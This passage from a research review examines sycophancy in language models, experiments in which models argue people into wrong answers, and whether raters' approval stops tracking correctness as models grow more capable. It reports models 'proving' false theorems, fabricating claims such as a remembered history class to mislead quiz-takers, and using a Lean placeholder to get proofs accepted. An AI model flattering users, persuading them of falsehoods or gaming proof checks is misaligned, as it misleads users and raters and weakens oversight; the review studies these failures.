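By 2025 the leading models could solve many math competition problems, which allowed a harder test of sycophancy. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 problems from that year's competitions into plausible but false statements. For example, one problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon, and the altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, which is wrong. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked every statement. A model counted as sycophantic if it missed the flaw and "proved" the false statement. A panel of three model verdicts classified the responses and agreed with human labels 95 percent of the time.

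The last two columns of the table cover only the problems that require a proof, and split them by whether the model could solve the original version.

| Model | Sycophantic, all problems | Original problems solved | Sycophantic where it solved the original | Sycophantic where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 58.2% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
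| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 43.8% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 33.5% | 43.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 37.6% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 48.4% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

Across the ten models tested, those that solved more problems tended to be less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.62. With so few models, that falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The correlation would be about −0.88 without DeepSeek-V3.1, which was good at mathematics but the most sycophantic of all.

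A larger model can be more sycophantic than a smaller one. Qwen3-235B has nearly sixty times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B and solved slightly more of the original problems, but it accepted more of the false statements.

Cases where the model had solved the original problem are better evidence of sycophancy, because ignorance is a less likely explanation. GPT-5 did much better than the other models on these. On problems it couldn't solve, it accepted nearly half of the false statements, slightly more than GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4 accepted on theirs, though its unsolved problems were probably harder. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the benefit of capability disappears at the limit of what a model can do, where a human reader is also least likely to spot the flaw. *BrokenMath* did not test whether the false proofs convinced anyone.

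Some of the failures had little to do with ability. When the researchers told the models to check whether the statement was true before starting, DeepSeek-V3.1's sycophancy rate fell by 34.1 points, which shows that it could already find many of the flaws.

### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is the largest study of how models respond to users' personal behaviour. It compared 11 models with human advisers on everyday requests for advice. The advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned 39 percent of the time, and the models did so "48% more" on average.

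This could mean a rate of about 58 percent (39 × 1.48) or about 87 percent (39 + 48). The higher figure is more likely, because the paper labels its results as differences from the human baseline. It uses the same label where that baseline is zero and a ratio would be impossible. The study's headline figure of 49 percent is also the average of its results on three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47), and averaging them this way makes sense only if they are percentage points.

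These rates cover only answers that took a clear position, a median of 885 out of 3,027 per model. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting give the same overall pattern.

The 51 percent is how often the models sided with the writer across 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to reply with one of two verdicts. A model choosing at random would have sided with the writer 50 percent of the time, so this result alone doesn't show that the models were taking the user's side.

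A better test is to present the same conflict from each side, which can reveal sycophancy even if nobody knows who was right. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models affirmed the user from both sides in 48 percent of cases. Coin tosses would produce that result 25 percent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people that provide some of the evidence about human perception that Batzner and colleagues found missing. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to either justify or condemn their behaviour. Those whose behaviour was justified rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers about 9 percent higher in quality and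 were more inclined to use the model again. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgment.

Participants approved more of answers that made them less willing to consider their own faults. The comparison exaggerates the effect of sycophancy because the other model was told to treat the user's actions as morally unacceptable, and there was no neutral condition. The participants may also have been right about some of their conflicts, and there is no answer key to check this against.

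### Size, preference training and release date

Between 2022 and 2026, models grew larger and went through more preference training, and their developers learned more about sycophancy. Comparing an old small model with a new large one therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family isolates it better, and recent comparisons of this kind mostly contradict the early trend of sycophancy increasing with size.

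*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models were less likely to agree with a user's mistake and more likely to keep a correct answer. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size among small models that score pictures of fantasy characters, although its statistics imply a sample of only six models. *SyPS* (2026) found a weaker pattern. Its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to social cues, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely, so model family and training probably matter as much as size.

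Preference training seems to increase sycophancy. A study of 17 models, cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, reports that alignment tuning amplified sycophancy, while greater size and reasoning training strengthened resistance to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) varied the amount of preference data. Sycophancy rose with the number of comparisons, and it took at least 75,000 to match the level of the fully trained model. Removing more than 70 percent of the full dataset made no difference, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by deleting a few bad examples.

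These opposing effects would explain why studies disagree. A larger model is more likely to know the right answer, so preference training has fewer agreeing responses to amplify. But to test the fifth premise, which concerns size and preference training together, researchers would have to give models of several sizes the same preference training and see whether sycophancy increases more in the larger ones. Neither the early results on PaLM nor the later ones on size alone can show whether it does.

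In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, larger models abandoned correct answers less often, but when they did, their confidence in the new, wrong answer tended to rise. If that confidence shows in the wording, users will see fewer sycophantic errors from larger models but will find each one harder to recognise.

### Whether later training has reversed the trend

For open agreement with a false claim, the early trend no longer holds in general, and targeted training is plausibly part of the reason. Wei and colleagues' experiment shows that such training can work. They also noticed in 2023 that ChatGPT and Bard, which had received extra training, were not significantly sycophantic on their tests. Anthropic has worked on the problem since then, and in December 2025 it described its latest models as "the least sycophantic of any to date" (Associated Press, 2026). That is the company's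 own assessment, and growing capability could explain some of the improvement. Progress has also been uneven, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed.

Methods that reduce open agreement may do little about subtler forms of sycophancy. Wei and colleagues needed claims whose truth was known, which isn't available for questions such as whether someone treated a friend fairly. Petrov and colleagues had a gold label and trained Qwen3-4B on 13,000 suitable examples, but its sycophancy rate fell only from 55.6 to 51 percent. In *Gotta Catch them all*, three hypothesised kinds of sycophancy were hard to tell apart from the text alone (a classifier reached 57.8 percent accuracy) but perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. Training that suppresses one kind could therefore leave the others intact.

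Cheng and colleagues give an example that a test of agreement would miss. A user says "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies that she did what was right for her. The reply contradicts her stated belief but may still be what she hoped to hear. They found that models endorsed users' conduct very often in 2025, but they did not follow successive versions of the same models, so their results don't show whether this has become more or less common.

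Even in mathematics, a better sycophancy score doesn't always mean that a model corrects the user. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check each statement first, most of the improvement came from answers that proved the correct theorem without pointing out the user's mistake. The benchmark counts these answers as non-sycophantic, but a user who reads only the conclusion may still believe the false theorem.

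## Whether models can argue people into wrong answers

A sycophantic answer repeats something the user already believes. If a rater has no opinion, or the right one, she will approve a wrong answer only if something in it convinces her. Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to test how well models convince people. In one, a model argues about a political or social issue and the researchers measure how far people's opinions move. In the other, the question has a right answer, and the researchers count how many people give a wrong one after talking to the model. The opinion studies are larger and show more about what makes a model persuasive. But nobody can check whether a person who moves ten points towards a policy has made an error, so only the second kind applies directly to raters.

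The truth advantage is a persuader's success rate when arguing for a true answer minus its success rate when arguing for a false one. If the listener is a rater, this is the hit rate minus the false positive rate, or h − f. When it is zero, people accept false answers as readily as true ones. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's explanations had a truth advantage of 22 percentage points.

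### A quiz with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people in the United States, 888 to take a ten-question quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. Some quiz-takers worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader and some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Everyone earned £5, and the most persuasive persuaders and most accurate quiz-takers earned another £10.

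In one conversation, Claude told a quiz-taker that Darwin had sailed on HMS Endeavour, not the Beagle, and claimed to remember this from a class on the history of science.

Quiz-takers gave the answer Claude argued for 88.6 percent of the time when it was right and 45.7 percent of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 percent. The truth advantage was therefore about 43 points for Claude and 50 for the humans. But these figures make people look better at resisting false arguments than they were, because people knew many of the answers already. The share of questions they answered correctly shows this:

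| Quiz-taker's partner | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

(The success rates don't match this table exactly because they score forecasting questions by the recent trend, not by what later happened.)

People working alone chose the right answer 70 percent of the time and the wrong one 30 percent, so even a persuader who said nothing would have had a truth advantage of about 40 points. The share of answers Claude changed is more informative. Arguing for the right answer prevented about 41 percent of the errors people would otherwise have made, while arguing for the wrong answer made them miss about 22 percent of the questions they would otherwise have got right. By this measure, the truth advantage was only about 19 points.

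People also seemed to become warier of Claude after it misled them. On the first question, Claude was about 13 points more successful than the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point per question. The decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz-takers who had stayed at least 80 percent confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its advice afterwards. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way.

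In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's lead over humans to words such as "absolutely" and "completely", which fits the earlier evidence that raters trust a confident tone. In a follow-up with 559 new participants, another model, DeepSeek v3, misled people more often than the human persuaders had (34.7 versus 28.2 percent on comparable questions), but was not significantly better at leading them to right answers. This comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first study.

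### When people are unsure

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts that were hard enough that people got only about half right. After exclusions, the four experiments had 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants. The first three used psychology undergraduates, and the fourth used online workers paid $11 for the session. Nobody earned more for being accurate, so participants had less reason to be careful than the quiz-takers.

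Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth), and it argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant.

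The success rates below cover only conversations in which the participant started with the answer the persuader argued against. This avoids the problem with the quiz, where a persuader got credit for answers people would have given anyway.

| Conversation | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, models in all four experiments | 82% | 60% | 22 points |
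| Final, models in three experiments | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Final, GPT-5 only | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| Final, human advisors | 65% | 33% | 32 points |

(The final conversations of the third experiment are missing because the model always argued for a false answer in them.)

Jones and colleagues found that the drop from 22 points to 3 was better explained by how they had chosen the questions than by people getting used to an advisor and no longer noticing falsehoods. The first conversation was about a question the participant had answered confidently, but in the first two experiments the final one was about a question on which the participant was very unsure. In the researchers' statistical model, the truth advantage was about 1 point for people who were 50 percent confident in their initial answer and about 17 points for people who were 90 percent confident.

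Nearly all of this difference comes from people who were right to begin with. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90 percent, the model's predicted success in talking them out of the right answer fell from 82 to 60 percent. For people who were initially wrong, its predicted success in correcting them fell only from 83 to 77 percent. Among unsure participants, then, an argument for a false answer worked about as well as an argument for a true one. The analysis was exploratory, but a rater judging a task she can't check is likely to be similarly unsure.

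Being confident in a correct answer only partly protected participants from being talked out of it. In the third experiment, the final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and that confidence averaged 95 percent. The model talked 42 percent of participants out of the right answer. A one-line message that stated the wrong answer without arguing for it did so 17 percent of the time, so most of the effect came from the conversation.

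True answers also seem to get their advantage from conversation. In the third experiment, one-line messages naming a true answer were no more effective than those naming a false one. False positions may be harder to defend when a listener can ask questions. Models also sometimes gave in. Across the experiments, they abandoned the assigned answer in 8 percent of conversations when it was false and in one of 1,467 when it was true. Without the conversations in which a model gave in, the overall advantage for true answers fell just below the usual standard for statistical significance. GPT-5 never gave in during 702 conversations, whereas GPT-4.5 had done so in 4.6 percent of its arguments for false answers on the same set of questions. Some of the advantage may therefore disappear as models get better at following instructions.

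### What a good record does

The first four conversations gave each model a track record of arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. A model that had been right four times then persuaded participants in 95 percent of final conversations, while one that had been wrong four times still persuaded them in 61 percent.

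In the second experiment, participants never learned the correct answers, and the two models succeeded about equally often (90 and 89 percent). Participants estimated that the consistently wrong model had made more mistakes, but they followed its advice about as often. Their trust in the models was high from the first conversation, and they generally lost it only when they learned that a model had been wrong.

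Raters who seldom find out whether their verdicts were right are closer to the participants in the second experiment. It would be natural to conclude that they need feedback, but the third experiment suggests that feedback can also make people easier to mislead. It produced these success rates for models arguing against a right answer that the participant had held with great confidence:

| Model's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
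|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Each cell covers only about 50 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a capable model is right most of the time, and feedback would show people this. They would then have good reason to trust it, and would be more likely to accept its occasional errors. The fifth premise could therefore hold even if a more capable model argued no more convincingly for its wrong answers, because people might accept more of them based on its record.

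### Moving opinions

Participants in the experiments on checkable answers faced ordinary people or a single model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with highly skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation.

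Randomly chosen crowdworkers moved opinions 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the models beat them by 8.2 points. On the same measure, roughly the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants moved opinions by 7.2 points, 5.6 fewer than the models. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the models. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 as well as a bonus for each conversation. After further coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

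The models' lead seems to come mainly from how much they write. A model's average reply was 294 words long and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without those limits, participants had to take in far more claims than they could check, and a rater with a few minutes to judge a long answer has the same problem.

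An average shift in opinion can also hide large differences between people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then partly changed back. If raters differ as much, a moderate average false positive rate could come from one group that is very easily convinced and another that is hardly ever convinced.

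### Size, training and instructions

For the fifth premise, the best evidence on what makes a model more persuasive is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adult crowdworkers in the UK each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They received a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges, but the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

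The researchers measured scale by the computation used in pre-training, which grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. They compared the gain from scale with the gains from several other changes:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much pre-training computation | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o's version of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
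| A reward model choosing each reply, open models | 2.3 points |
| A reward model choosing each reply, leading commercial models | 0.6 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 points |

Larger models were more persuasive, but with steeply diminishing returns. Going from 10 units of computation to 100 adds only as many points as going from 1 to 10, and takes ten times as much extra computation. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Hackenburg and others that reports diminishing returns to model size for single political messages. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between scale and persuasion. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be equal in scale, so the difference in persuasiveness between them probably came from later training.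 That difference was larger than the 3.2 points the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation.

The reward-model result is the closest to RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each message would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, they generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method, best-of-N with persuasion as the reward, worked on people whose reactions had not been used to train the reward model. It increased the opinion change produced by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o produced.

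That result supports the fourth premise, since the replies that the reward model scored higher were more persuasive. It doesn't support a simple version of the fifth, because selection helped the leading commercial models less, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike and choosing among them made less difference. A small model under strong optimisation pressure can be as persuasive as a much larger one without it, so developers can't assume that small models are safe in this respect.

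Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims by the models and found that the training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. The instruction to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies they tried. With that instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

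People therefore responded to the amount of apparent evidence even as its quality fell. The false claims may not have been more persuasive than the true ones. A model that makes many claims may run out of accurate ones and start inventing others, so the falsehoods could be a by-product of quantity. But a reward for persuading people gives the model no incentive to stop when it runs out of accurate claims.

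None of these opinion experiments measures the truth advantage, so they can't show whether greater capability helps wrong answers more than right ones. Comparing models with humans gives only a hint. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 persuaded people more often than the human advisors did and had a smaller truth advantage, but the difference in truth advantage was not significant. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude's truth advantage was smaller than the humans' on simple success rates, but larger when the share of errors removed is compared with the share of right answers spoiled (19 points for Claude against 15 for the humans). A proper test would have several models from one family argue for true and false answers to the same questions. The experiments on consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, come closer to this and belong with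 the evidence on debate.

### How far the results apply to raters

In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade. Liu and colleagues and Jones and colleagues also explicitly allowed them to say false things. This is intended sophistry, so the results don't show what ordinary RLHF does. Without the instruction to persuade, the effect could be smaller, because a model that isn't trying to win an argument may admit its doubts. It could also be larger because, as Jones and colleagues point out, a persuader might be more convincing when it chooses its own position or makes an honest mistake.

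Raters also often read a single answer instead of holding a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, so the figures from conversations may be too high for such raters. But questioning a model sometimes exposes the flaws in a false position, and a rater who reads only a single answer can't do that.

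Both studies with checkable answers included a mild warning. Liu and colleagues told quiz-takers that their partner's input might not be helpful, and Jones and colleagues told participants to think critically because the advisor might be wrong. Many people followed false advice anyway. The warnings may still have helped somewhat, since neither study had a group without one for comparison. A more specific warning, such as "this model will sometimes lie to you", could work better.

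Both studies also banned web searches. This may be their biggest difference from a well-run rating project, since access to sources made people more accurate in the experiment by Si and colleagues. The results apply best when a rater has no source to consult or no time to use one.

Trained raters may be harder to fool than students and crowdworkers, but knowledge of the subject may not be the reason. Jones and colleagues found that participants who reported knowing more physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first but no better at resisting the model's arguments. Participants who said they enjoyed thinking hard resisted somewhat better. Few participants claimed advanced knowledge, so these results are weak evidence about real experts.

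Simulating the raters, as Williams and colleagues simulated users, would make such experiments much cheaper. But Moore and colleagues found that when an ordinary language model played the listener, the listener's beliefs did not change the way people's do. A simulation that explicitly tracked the listener's beliefs looked much more human, although another language model made that judgment.

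## At what capability approval would stop tracking correctness

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were unsure of an answer accepted arguments for false answers about as often as arguments for true ones. If raters do the same, their approval carries no information about which answers are right, and training on it can't make a model more accurate. According to the argument, models will reach this point as they become more capable.

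### Where the gains run out

A threshold only makes sense for a particular kind of task, group of raters and fixed amount of time per answer. It is the level of capability beyond which more training on those raters' approval no longer raises correctness, although training on the right answers still would. Without that last condition, a model that had reached the limit of its ability would count as past the threshold.

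In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions, with 50 right answers, 20 convincing errors and 30 obvious ones. Raters approve 80 percent of the right answers, 80 percent of the convincing errors and 10 percent of the obvious ones. In each round of training, the model learns to imitate the answers they approved. Correctness rises to 68 percent after one round and 71 percent after two, but it never passes 71.4 percent, because nearly all the remaining errors are convincing ones, which raters approve as often as right answers. Meanwhile the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve, climbs from 38 percent towards 80.

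If a more capable model gets 60 answers right and makes 35 convincing errors and 5 obvious ones, training on approval can add only about 3 points. If it makes no obvious errors, training on approval adds nothing. Such a model may still be reliable. One that gives 90 right answers and makes 10 convincing errors has also passed the threshold, but the raters can't help it improve further.

Approval can also stop tracking correctness because raters reject right answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a textbook from November 2026, warns that people may give very low ratings to correct or insightful answers they can't fully understand. Approval carries no information about correctness once raters approve right and wrong answers at the same rate, whether because they reject more right answers or accept more wrong ones.

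### One model, many thresholds

How soon raters reach this point depends largely on what it costs to check an answer:

| Task | What settles whether the answer is right | Cost of checking | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with full tests | Running the tests | Little, once someone has written the tests | Whether the tests cover everything that matters |
| Formally checked proof | A proof-checking program | Computing time | Whether the formal statement means what it should |
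| Unformalised proof | Specialists reading it | Days to years | Every step |
| Long research report | Specialists, and sometimes new experiments | Days or more | The methods, the evidence and the conclusions |
| Personal advice | What happens afterwards, if that is clear | Months or years | What would count as a good outcome |

A model can therefore be past the threshold for one task and well short of it for another. Two announcements from late 2026 show that the form of an answer can matter more than its length. OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question in mathematical physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists was withholding the 1,147-page proof until it was convinced the proof was correct.

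On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls it far too long for any person to digest. Yet Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library certified it within a day. The mathematician Daniel Litt said it was extremely likely to be correct but that no human understood it yet.

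Formal checking leaves people to check the statement of a theorem, which is usually far shorter than its proof, but they can still get it wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI audits found formalisation mistakes in 11 of 50 statements that people had formalised and reviewed. Models can also take shortcuts. One audit, cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had accepted, because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result.

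A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, but don't claim to know whether the written proof is right. A rater who assumed Lean had checked the written argument could approve a flawed one.

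No program can check whether personal advice is good, and experts may disagree about it, as the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did. The study also cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers report no statistics on agreement between raters, so readers can't even tell how consistent the ratings were.

### Why stronger models might be harder to judge

A stronger model can attempt tasks that fewer people can check. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten small results from their current research as a challenge called First Proof. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts judged about five of the solutions from OpenAI's internal model to be correct. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

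The errors in model-written proofs can also be hard to find. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes First Proof entries that cited a published result as if it were stronger than it was, or buried a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. As obvious errors disappear, raters have fewer clues that they should look more closely. *K2-Horizon* (2026) similarly describes the problems in papers written with AI help as harder to spot on the surface.

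Stronger models may also be better at predicting how raters will behave. A model that can work out which steps a rater will check has more ways to get an error approved. This part of the argument is weaker, because larger models are now often less sycophantic than smaller ones, and the evidence on persuasion shows smaller gains as models get larger.

### Why they might be easier to judge

The most direct reply is that stronger models are right more often, so raters have fewer errors to miss. Developers can also train models on outcomes that a program has checked, which keeps raters' mistakes out of the reward. OpenAI's ten mathematical results of August 2026 all came with Lean proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reviewed the published assessments of these results and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results, though it did not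 rule out unresolved gaps.

Only some tasks have outcomes that can be checked, and it is uncertain how far the accuracy a model learns from them carries over to other tasks. Training on checked outcomes can also make answers harder to read, as Kirchner and colleagues found with school mathematics. Raters may approve few of the correct answers that they can't follow.

AI can also make checking easier. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people graded thousands of model-written proofs, and after the first several hundred they received an AI summary of each proof's possible problems. They said the summaries made them faster and more accurate. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 possible errors that an AI check had flagged in model-written proofs and confirmed 26. When the model tried those 26 proofs again with a summary of the error to avoid, it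 got them all right. The experts didn't search for errors unaided, so the study doesn't show how many they would have found alone.

Human experts are not a perfect standard either. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that *The Open Proof Corpus* found human graders to be 90.4 percent accurate. This presumably means agreement with other human graders, since people also supplied the labels. On graph theory proofs, *GTBench* (2026) reports agreement of 0.57 and 0.52 between two of its experts, where 1 is perfect. A model acting as judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

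In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the reviewers caught 93. All seven errors they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't measure false alarms, which could waste much of the time these tools save.

AI help with checking answers is least reliable where people most need it. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), models at first endorsed incorrect published proofs and defended them with plausible but unfounded arguments. They became useful once a person suspected where the flaw was. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a model judge was 15.5 points less accurate on questions where a model needed a user's feedback to improve its answer. If an assistant misses the same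 errors as the model it checks, its approval adds little evidence that the answer is correct.

Repeating such a check may not help much. Liu describes a number theory paper in which three leading AI systems found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, a tool that uses one agent to propose errors and another to test them, then found one. Liu's notes cover several tools built by his own collaborators, so this is a selected success, but it shows that repeated reviews can miss an error.

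### Fewer errors on harder tasks

Both arguments can be right, because the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, (1 − C)f, can fall even as the false positive rate f rises. In the earlier example, correctness rose from 50 to 80 percent and f rose from 40 to 60 percent, yet this share fell from 20 to 12 percent. On a fixed set of tasks, this share falls whenever the proportion of wrong answers shrinks by a larger factor than f grows.

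But people give better models harder work. Suppose the improved model in that example is right on only 40 percent of some harder tasks, and raters again approve 60 percent of its errors. Approved wrong answers then make up 36 percent of its output on those tasks. If those tasks are a third of its work, the overall share is back to 20 percent. The improved model could then do more damage than the old one if mistakes on the harder tasks are more harmful. The total number of approved errors also grows if people ask the new model more questions.

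### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The company warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof by late November.

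The warning proved justified a day after the release, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Liu later reported that OSVerify had found mistakes in 11 of OpenAI's preprints that OpenAI's own model had missed.

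The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4 percent of the total, but the error rate could be higher or lower, because some revisions only clarified a claim or corrected a citation and many manuscripts have had little independent scrutiny. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

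Some specialists couldn't judge the papers at all. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) recounts that one found the manuscript on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Mathematicians can reject or set aside a paper they can't follow without being misled, but a paid rater who has to choose between two such papers must rely on something other than correctness.

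The case therefore shows how quickly a model can produce work that people struggle to check. It is not evidence that approval training made the errors more convincing, because a sign error is an ordinary mistake and nobody has compared the manuscripts with ones the same model wrote before that training.

### Two papers by research agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus money for running experiments. The people who had written the original papers graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

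These reviewers had days to spend on a question they had studied for months, and they noticed hand-picked data and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. For them, the agents' reports were well short of the threshold. An ordinary reviewer has a few hours and may not know the subject. Kirgis and colleagues cite two tests in which separate conference committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them.

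The experiment also supports the idea that AI can help with checking. The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The agents mostly responded to the criticism by adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

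Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. The researchers plan further tests with stronger models, whose weaknesses may be harder to see.

### Forecasts, and how to test them

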